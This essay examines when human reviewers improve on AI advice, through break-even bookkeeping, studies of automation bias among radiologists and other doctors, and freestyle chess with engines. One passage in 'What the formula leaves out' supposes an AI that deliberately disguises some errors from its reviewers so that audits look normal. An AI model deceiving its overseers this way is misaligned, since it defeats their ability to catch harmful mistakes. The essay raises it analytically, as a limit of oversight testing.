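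A junior reviewer may also fail to improve accuracy because they know too little that the AI doesn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people and GPT-5-mini questions on factual knowledge, long documents and deception, among other subjects. The AI was right on 68.9% and individual people on 43.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If people could contribute only what they knew unaided, they could correct at most 29% of the AI's errors, and even then they would lower overall accuracy if they spoiled more than about 13% of its right answers. Seeing the AI's answer can help someone recognise a mistake they would have made alone, so 29% is not a strict limit.

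Reviewers who are less accurate than an AI can still add accuracy if they do something other than approve or overrule its final answers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which physical therapists were right on 75% of assessments and an AI on 87%. The therapists gave the AI feedback on the features behind its analysis, the AI produced a new assessment, and together they reached 93%. But such experiments are rare. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and in one of them people wrote better summaries alone than when they edited the AI's.

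### A test with used cars

A more recent experiment reports enough detail to calculate both rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professional dealers. Each saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently decided the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them, which made the break-even ratio 3.

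Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to create an error as to fix one. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice they saw (*r* = 9.7/25) and 28% of the right advice (*u* = 20.8/75), which is better than random. But they saw three times as much right advice as wrong advice, so *r*/*u* had to be above 3 for overrides to fix more errors than they created, and it was 1.4.

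The formula gives a final accuracy of 63.9%, which is also the average of the four groups in the experiment. The two must match because the formula is only bookkeeping. The experiment adds evidence that ordinary people can fall far short of the break-even ratio. Accepting every piece of advice would have given an expected accuracy of 75%.

Of the four groups, which saw different amounts of information, one saw only the AI's overall verdict and was right on 61.8% of trials. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, and was right on 66.9%. The second group mainly accepted more of the AI's advice, right and wrong, rather than overseeing it better. It overturned 23% of the AI's right answers, compared with 32% in the first group, and corrected about 35% of the wrong ones, compared with 44%.

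The effect was clearest when the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Showing people this agreement cut *u* from 29% to 20% and *r* from 37.5% to 25%. People caught a third fewer errors, but accuracy still rose by 3.8 points because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. The AI was 75% accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so their agreement was not evidence that it was right. A hospital that judged a new display by final accuracy alone could easily mistake this persuasion for better checking.

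No group judged the cars without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the advice helped people or how many of them would have been less accurate than the AI on their own. Participants also received a fixed payment and no feedback. A doctor with a patient's health at stake might check the advice more carefully than they did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed fracture usually matters more than a false alarm. Suppose it does five times as much harm, and all 150 of the AI's errors per 1,000 scans are missed fractures. Without review, the total harm is 150 × 5 = 750 units. The junior corrects 45 of these errors and adds 85 new ones. If all the new errors are false alarms, the total harm falls to 105 × 5 + 85 = 610 units. The junior's review is then worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy from 85% to 81%.

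This conclusion depends on which mistakes the junior makes. The review breaks even if 35 of the 85 new errors are missed fractures. If 40 are, the total cost is 770 and the department would be better off without the review. The department should therefore measure *u* and *r* separately for scans with and without fractures before deciding whether a cautious junior is worth having.

Very rare errors are harder to test for. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may make sense even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent a few extremely harmful mistakes. But an ordinary test can't show whether they do. If the AI makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 10,000 scans, a test of 250 scans has about a 2.5% chance of including one. By the 3/*q* rule, ruling out an error rate that high would take 30,000 clean audits. Seeding errors is more practical, but it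 only tests for disasters that someone has thought of.

The number of cases also matters, because the formula gives an error rate, not a total. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

Finally, the formula assumes that errors in the test resemble errors in use. That would not be true of an AI that deliberately misleads its reviewers. Suppose the senior corrects 105 of 150 ordinary errors but none of 10 that the AI disguised. The overall correction rate is 66%, close to the usual 70%, so nothing looks wrong. If those 10 errors matter most, the senior's good record on ordinary scans offers little protection.

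Methods that help people with ordinary errors may not help with disguised ones. Xu and colleagues had an AI split difficult questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions about facts, long texts and expert knowledge, but did not raise it on any of the three sets about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, not about whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

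## How AI advice affects junior and senior doctors

Correction and false override rates may vary with a doctor's experience. Several research teams have tested how doctors at different levels respond to right and wrong AI advice, but some of the doctors they call experts were less accurate than the AI.

### Wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to advice that was sometimes wrong. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The rating helps determine what happens to the patient next, but it isn't a diagnosis. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

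| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The very experienced group averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch, who led the study, had expected wrong advice to mislead the less experienced readers and was surprised that it also misled the most experienced.

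The table also gives both rates in the break-even condition. The right-hand column is *r*, and *u* is 100% minus the middle column. For the very experienced group, *r* is 45.5% and *u* is 17.7%, a ratio of 2.6. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%), so radiologists needed a ratio above 2.3 to add accuracy. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would get 71% correct, slightly better than the suggestions, while the inexperienced ones, whose ratio was about 1, would get only 62%. An AI that is 85% accurate requires a ratio of 5.7, far higher than any group's. The real values of *u* may be lower, though, because two competent radiologists can put the same image in neighbouring categories.

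It is also unclear how many of the errors the wrong advice caused, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. The radiologists might have misread some of those 12 mammograms anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how large that share can be. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) where the AI ran in the background and they could not. Most of the apparent over-reliance was therefore probably error that the doctors would have made alone, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

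In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at the same scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On those scans, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones.

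Each group's 30 readings came from very few people, but the pattern matches the one in mammography. The very experienced readers resisted wrong advice much better here than in Dratsch's experiment, possibly because a mark on an artery shows the reader what to inspect, while a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulation could bias the results in either direction. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and radiologists who noticed this may have become more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rarer. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made radiologists trust the AI more than they would normally trust a new product.

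Wrong AI advice can also change what doctors recommend for a patient, even when they read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) gave each breast image a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do about it. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, its effect on the residents' categories was not statistically significant. But in 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. A department that tested only its residents' readings would miss these changes.

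### Explanations help some doctors more than others

An explanation of the AI's advice might help a less experienced doctor notice when the advice is wrong. Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three experience levels, read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice plus heatmaps. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

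When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists had formed their own opinion, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. Heatmaps reduced this to 17.8%. Each pair of radiologists read 60 of these cases. The least experienced pair improved most, from 25 errors (41.7%) to 12 (20.0%), while the most experienced pair went from 18 (30.0%) to about 10.

Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers set up the test. The radiologists used the heatmaps last, after seeing the same examinations twice, although at least a month passed between sessions. The staged errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. If the heatmaps came from the original AI and the researchers changed only its recommendation, a heatmap could contradict the altered advice and expose the mistake, whereas a real mistake might come with an equally mistaken heatmap.

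Recording an opinion first didn't solve the problem either. In another 180 readings, the radiologists saw altered advice only after giving their own opinion, and in 33.9% of readings they changed a correct opinion to match the advice. Heatmaps halved this rate too.

Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from large language models (LLMs). Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised their odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. In one case, the model gave a persuasive argument for the wrong type of tumour, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis. Greater expertise was associated with 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

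Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin disease by researchers at MIT and elsewhere that found an even larger difference between laypeople and doctors. Laypeople trusted an LLM's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care doctors usually caught the errors and did best with a prediction and no explanation. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that doctors check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

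The laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu's account could still explain why heatmaps helped the less experienced radiologists, while written rationales can mislead weaker readers. Someone with modest training can compare a coloured region with the image underneath, but needs medical knowledge to find a flaw in a fluent paragraph about tumours.

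### When the AI marks nothing

An AI that misses a cancer gives the doctor no mark or argument to question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten mammogram readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases that it wrongly marked.

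When reading alone, the median reader detected 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI, this fell to 39%. The study had no inexperienced group for comparison, but long experience evidently didn't protect these readers from the AI's omissions.

Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixated slightly less often with AI (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. This is plausible, but the change was small. A reading with no AI marks took about 25 seconds, so the difference is less than one fixation per reading. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The overall fixation rate can't distinguish this from a failure to look in the right place.

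Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI even on cancer-free cases that it had wrongly marked. Median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39% on these cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Readers may have found such low scores reassuring, but they always read the cases without the AI first, so familiarity with the cases could also have helped.

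Doctors who reliably catch an AI's false alarms may therefore still overlook its omissions. If the radiology department tests its senior doctors only on false marks, they could pass easily and still miss cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

### Why less experienced doctors gained more on brain scans

AI advice is usually right, and less experienced doctors often have more to gain from it. In a study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, Schramm and colleagues tested this with 12 doctors and 40 difficult brain MRI cases. Four were neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and nerves, four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology.

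In *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, each doctor looked at a scan, read a short medical history, described the main finding and listed up to three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses from that doctor's description, and the doctor could revise the list. The model did not interpret the scan itself, so if the doctor overlooked something or described it badly, its suggestions were based on incomplete or misleading information.

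The table gives the published results, as AuntMinnieEurope reports them. Each figure is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the top three. The last column covers the models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which all received the doctors' descriptions.

| Doctors | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4.1 | Models given these doctors' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2–67.1% |
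| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8–83.8% |

The neuroradiologists got the best suggestions from the models because they wrote the most correct and complete descriptions. But they already knew most of the diagnoses and gained only 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The neurology and neurosurgery residents got the worst suggestions and gained 19.4 points. The models could presumably help a resident who had described an abnormality accurately but couldn't name the disease that caused it, though they could help much less if the resident had not seen the abnormality. *The Expertise Paradox*, the study's preprint, reports a statistically significant decline in benefit as experience increased.

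The groups differed less in the share of their errors that AI assistance removed. Working alone, the neurology and neurosurgery residents were wrong on 56.8% of cases, and AI assistance removed about a third of those errors. It also removed just over a third of the radiology residents' errors and about a quarter of the neuroradiologists'. So the less experienced doctors gained much more mainly because they had more errors to correct.

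Only the neuroradiologists clearly did better with AI than the models did by themselves from the same descriptions. Both groups of residents improved greatly with AI, but they roughly matched the models or did slightly worse. This fits the break-even condition, although "AI alone" is an awkward comparison because the AI depends on a doctor's description.

The experiment may overstate how much AI advice helps doctors in ordinary work. The doctors saw the AI's suggestions when they took a second look at a case they had just considered, and doing so without AI might also have improved some answers. The researchers chose difficult cases, where a list of possible diagnoses is most useful. Doctors could also name three diseases for each case, so they could get credit for an AI suggestion that they might not have chosen as their only diagnosis.

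Whether doctors count as junior or senior to an AI system can depend on how many answers are allowed. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* tested two older models on 127 brain tumours. Board-certified radiologists put the right diagnosis first in 69.3% of cases, compared with 50.4% for the better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With three guesses, the radiologists scored 80.7% and the model 85.0%. The comparison favours the AI, because the models received structured radiology reports while the doctors saw only images and basic facts about the patient.

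### Evidence that experience doesn't predict the benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, found that giving AI to a hospital's least experienced doctors doesn't reliably produce the largest gains. They analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 possible findings, the radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patient had it. Yu and colleagues measured how far these estimates were from a reference value.

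The effect of AI varied widely among radiologists. Across all findings, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points with AI and another's rose by 1.3, compared with unaided errors of about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Measured unaided accuracy was also a poor predictor. The estimated gains were larger for weaker radiologists, but the difference was not statistically significant.

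Yu and colleagues also showed how easily researchers can find such a pattern by mistake. Suppose 100 radiologists, all 75% accurate, each read 50 scans alone. By luck, the lower-scoring half will average about 70% and the higher-scoring half about 80%. If they then read another 50 scans with an AI that has no effect on them, both halves will average about 75%. The AI will seem to have helped the weak readers by five points and harmed the strong ones by five.

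Yu and colleagues avoided regression to the mean by measuring each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more when they used the same cases for both, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

Regression to the mean can't explain the brain MRI result, because Schramm and colleagues grouped the doctors by training before the test, not by their scores on it. The wider range of skill in that study is a better explanation. The doctors ranged from residents without radiology training, who were right on 43% of cases, to specialists, who were right on 83%. Everyone in the chest X-ray study was a radiologist, and half had more than six years of experience. The difference between a radiologist with four years' experience and one with twelve may be too small, or vary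 too much from person to person, to predict how they will use AI.

The tools also differed. GPT-4.1 suggested diseases that a resident might not have thought of, whereas the chest X-ray AI gave only probabilities for a fixed list of findings and didn't show where they were. A less experienced radiologist who couldn't see a lesion would learn only that the AI rated one as likely. Yu and colleagues used an AI's real predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues staged wrong suggestions. Staging errors makes it easier to see who resists bad advice, but it doesn't show how much doctors gain overall from a normal mix of right and wrong advice.

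In the study by Yu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy on a case mattered more than the radiologist's experience. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference value, the radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. Overestimates also tended to do more harm than underestimates of the same size. This seems to conflict with the mammography finding that missed cancers were the greater danger, but the two studies measured different things. Taib and colleagues counted how many known cancers a reader detected, while Yu and colleagues averaged errors across many patients and 15 findings.

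In the chest X-ray study, skill didn't predict how much the AI helped a radiologist, but those who were more accurate alone were generally still more accurate with AI. A hospital that needs the best final reading should therefore prefer them. Yu and colleagues recommend finding out who benefits by measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on cases that resemble the hospital's own.

### When experienced doctors reject good advice

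Experienced doctors are often better at resisting wrong advice, but they may also reject correct advice. If the senior doctor in the running example overruled 12% of the AI's correct readings instead of 3%, their review would lose almost all its benefit.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. It adds that this protects them against wrong advice but may also lead them to underuse accurate advice.

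An experiment in *Do as AI say* suggests that experts judge advice better but are also biased against AI. Radiologists and other physicians rated the quality of diagnostic advice, and the radiologists' ratings distinguished accurate from inaccurate advice much more clearly. But only the radiologists gave significantly lower ratings when told the advice came from an AI instead of a person. Recognising bad advice makes a reviewer more accurate, but marking down all AI advice raises *u* along with *r*, which lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right.

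In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and three months later with an AI that was 95% accurate on the main diagnosis.

| Doctors | Alone | With AI | Accepted the AI's answer after initially disagreeing | Rejections as a share of all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
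| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 50 of 76 (66%) | 8.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 157 of 187 (84%) | 6.0% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 188 of 236 (80%) | 9.6% |

The professors started well ahead of the senior residents but finished behind them. When their first answer differed from the AI's, the professors were less willing to change it. But because they disagreed with the AI less often, they rejected its answer in a smaller share of all readings than the junior residents did. The junior residents finished last, even though they accepted 80% of the AI's corrections.

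In the test, even the professors were less accurate than the AI, and every group would have done better on the main diagnosis by accepting all its answers. But the test probably overstated the AI's accuracy. The same two specialists labelled both the training images and the test images, so the AI may have learned their particular habits. The researchers also discarded every image on which the two disagreed. In a clinic, professors might be right more often when they disagree with the AI. There were also only three professors, so one stubborn person could account for much of the difference.

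Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion about experts from weaker evidence. They showed 22 endoscopists videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of all decisions, the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice. The paper reports that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right. But this happened only 5 times among experts and 6 times among non-experts.

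The paper's full counts show almost no difference. When the AI was right, experts ended up wrong in 46 of 240 decisions (19%) and non-experts in 119 of 640 (19%). When it was wrong, experts ended up right in 33% of decisions and non-experts in 37%. The AI was right on 85% of decisions, so both groups needed a ratio of about 5.7 to add accuracy, and both had a ratio of about 2 or less. The "experts" were right on only 71% of cases before they saw the AI's advice, so they too were junior to it. (Even the grouping is uncertain, since the paper describes four experts but the number of expert decisions fits six people better.)

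In nearly all of the 165 cases where an endoscopist rejected correct AI advice, the endoscopist had made the wrong diagnosis before seeing the advice and kept it. When the researchers asked why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right". The experts were also more confident than the non-experts, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which would make such a feeling harder to change.

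These experiments lasted a few sessions, and doctors may respond differently after years with the same tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large hospital system as they used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. This is a large change from an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

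Years of experience had no clear relationship with how often a radiologist agreed with the AI, but individuals differed greatly. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. All of these radiologists were qualified to sign the final report, so the result is weak evidence about trainees. It suggests that, among qualified staff, a hospital can learn more from each doctor's record of overrides than from their seniority.

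Such a record doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking its flags carefully. Patients' later scans help only a little. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have gone after treatment. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan that soon, and they were probably not typical. A hospital whose rejection rate fell like this would need to test the same radiologists on scans with known answers to find out whether their judgement had improved.

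## What chess skill was worth once players had engines

Chess games have definite results, whereas hospitals often can't tell whether a doctor was right to overrule an AI. From 1998, organisers held events in which players could consult computer programs during their games. Researchers can compare the results with the players' recorded ratings in ordinary chess to work out how much chess skill mattered once everyone had a strong program.

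### Ratings, engines and centaurs

Chess federations measure skill with Elo ratings, which go up when a player scores better than expected and down when they score worse. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a player rated *d* points above the opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. A lead of 200 rating points is worth about 76% of the available score, and a lead of 900 is worth more than 99%.

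Chess engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves, overtook ordinary players long before they overtook the best. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov, a former world champion, estimated that machines in 1977 already played better than all but the top 5% of humans. Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue 20 years later. For those two decades, chess was in much the same position as the radiology department, with machines that outperformed most people but not the best. Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Playing Chess With the Devil*, put the top engines' ratings well above 3,100 even on a laptop, while the best humans struggled to reach 2,900.

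*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in which Kasparov and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov's explanation is that the computer cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. These ten games are weak early evidence that a shared tool can shrink the gap between two people of different skill.

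Players call a person who uses an engine during the game a centaur. Freestyle chess allows any combination of people, engines and databases.

### The 2005 tournament

The first big freestyle tournament took place on Playchess.com in 2005. Grandmasters entered with engines and human helpers. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, also took part. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both were eliminated in the main section.

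An unknown team called ZackS won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), its members were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398. They had three ordinary computers and four engines. In the final they won 2.5–1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who also had engines and was helped by a colleague rated above 2600. Without a computer, Cramton could expect to score about 0.5% against somebody rated 2600. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied.

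ZackS's success looks like more than luck. The final alone would be weak evidence, since it consisted of one win and three draws. But ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that ZackS had also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, a full point ahead of everyone else both times. Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series, according to ChessBase.

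The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on agreement between the engines. Each then investigated different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those from Shredder and Fritz. They had also studied how each engine evaluated particular types of position, so they had some idea of when to distrust it.

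ZackS did much of its work before the decisive game against Dobrov. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of practice games, and the team's strong 16th move came from a game he had found months earlier. By then the time added for each move had left ZackS with two minutes more than it started with, while Dobrov had used several minutes. The team spent the extra time exploring the position with its engines.

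The amateurs sometimes overruled the engines. On move 23 against Dobrov, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the amateurs moved their queen because they thought it would force his queen onto a worse square. They won, although that doesn't prove the override was right. They also made misjudgements, including one in the quarter-final that left them in a position they thought was probably lost.

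### How a weak player can catch a strong engine's mistake

Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good process had done better than a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, better than strong players with computers and a worse process. One tournament can't establish either claim, but there is a plausible explanation of how a weak player could help.

Lipton and Regan illustrate it with a puzzle about an engine that plays perfectly except in one position, where it chooses a losing move instead of a winning one. Alice, a weak player, doesn't know which position it is. She has the engine play both sides from its recommended move until the game ends. If her side wins, she plays the move. If her side loses, she tests the alternatives in the same way and switches to one that wins.

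With this method, Alice never throws away a winning position. If the engine has just made its one error, it plays correctly afterwards, so the losing result shows that the move was bad, and another move produces a win. Alice needs only patience and the ability to recognise checkmate, not an understanding of the position.

The method can fail if the engine makes a second, unrelated error while playing out the alternatives. A second engine can help, since it may not make the same mistakes. Real engines make more than one or two errors, and no human has time to play every line to checkmate, so the puzzle is only a simplified version of what freestyle teams do. But it shows that checking an answer can take much less skill than producing it when the consequences are easy to play out.

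### What a higher rating was worth

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) is a much larger study of whether strength at chess still mattered with engines. It examines the results of 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments, using 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017, including ordinary chess tournaments. In engine tournaments, people choose and adjust an engine, which then plays without them.

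The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of skill, a measure of how much players typically differ from the average. One standard deviation of ordinary chess skill was 183 Elo points. The researchers measured skill with engines separately, using each player's earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments.

| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
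| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of higher chess rating on chance of winning | +22 points | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of greater skill with engines | Not applicable | 7.6 points more likely to win | 8.4 points less likely to lose |

Chess skill may have been worth a little to centaurs, since higher-rated players lost slightly less often. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible and put it at 0.01%, but that appears to be the effect of a single Elo point. If so, a rating one standard deviation higher would reduce the chance of losing by about two percentage points, compared with 16 in ordinary chess.

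Engines also made clearly bad moves 84% rarer in centaur games than in ordinary ones. Strong players have an advantage partly because they avoid such moves, and an engine helps weaker players avoid them too.

It is less clear what the people who were good with engines did differently. The researchers inferred this skill from past results, so the finding mainly shows that some people consistently did better with engines than others. One clue is that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games, which fits ZackS's habit of comparing engines. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and the six with official chess ratings averaged a modest 1,994. The engine-chess result is less certain because it comes from 122 games and was no longer significant in the 74 where the engine's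 rating was known.

These players chose to enter, which may have affected the results. The average rating in centaur tournaments fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues think that strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage, and the main findings still held when they looked only at 2005 to 2008. Grandmasters may have done badly because they were new to the software. Arno Nickel, who directed a later freestyle tournament, took this view in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), describing the masters as somewhat computer-illiterate and expecting them to do better with training. If he is right, the early tournaments understated what chess skill could contribute once a strong player had learned to use the tools.

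The study's biggest limitation for reviewing AI is that practically all the players were far weaker than their engines. The engines had an average rating of 3,155 and the players a little over 1,800. The two rating scales are only roughly comparable, but if they are treated as the same, a typical player would score about one point in 2,400 games against a typical engine. A player rated 2,400 would score about one point in 80 games. The study found that chess skill hardly mattered among such players, which is no reason to think that the department's senior doctors would add as little as its juniors.

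### Did teams play better than engines alone?

The other half of Kasparov's claim is that a person with an engine could beat an engine alone. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, tested this by examining the moves themselves. Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers from the same period. He had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, judge the moves on three measures:

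- how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish
- how much worse the player's moves were, on average, by Stockfish's evaluation
- the same average error, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was.

Freestyle teams had 8 of the top 10 performances on the first measure, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If teams and engines had been equally good, each would have had about half. But on the two measures of error, the teams had slightly fewer than half of the top places.

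A team can match Stockfish more often and still have a larger average error if its occasional mistakes are bigger. This could have happened to people working under time pressure, but the rankings alone can't show whether it did. Regan traces the engines' good scores to one series of computer matches, in which the engines had two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, so the engines' extra time may explain some of the difference.

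Using Stockfish as the judge also means that a team could lose marks for finding a better move than Stockfish's. An earlier version of the study used Rybka, a worse choice because many of the freestyle teams had played with older versions of that engine. The newer comparison is fairer, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Kasparov's. Freestyle teams as a group were competitive with engines and better on one measure. Since Regan didn't separate weak players from strong ones, the comparison can't show whether a good process made up for a lack of skill.

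### How the human contribution shrank

The advantage of having a person on the team was already in doubt by 2007. That June, a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first in the main event of the sixth freestyle tournament, which had 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came sixth in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master, won.

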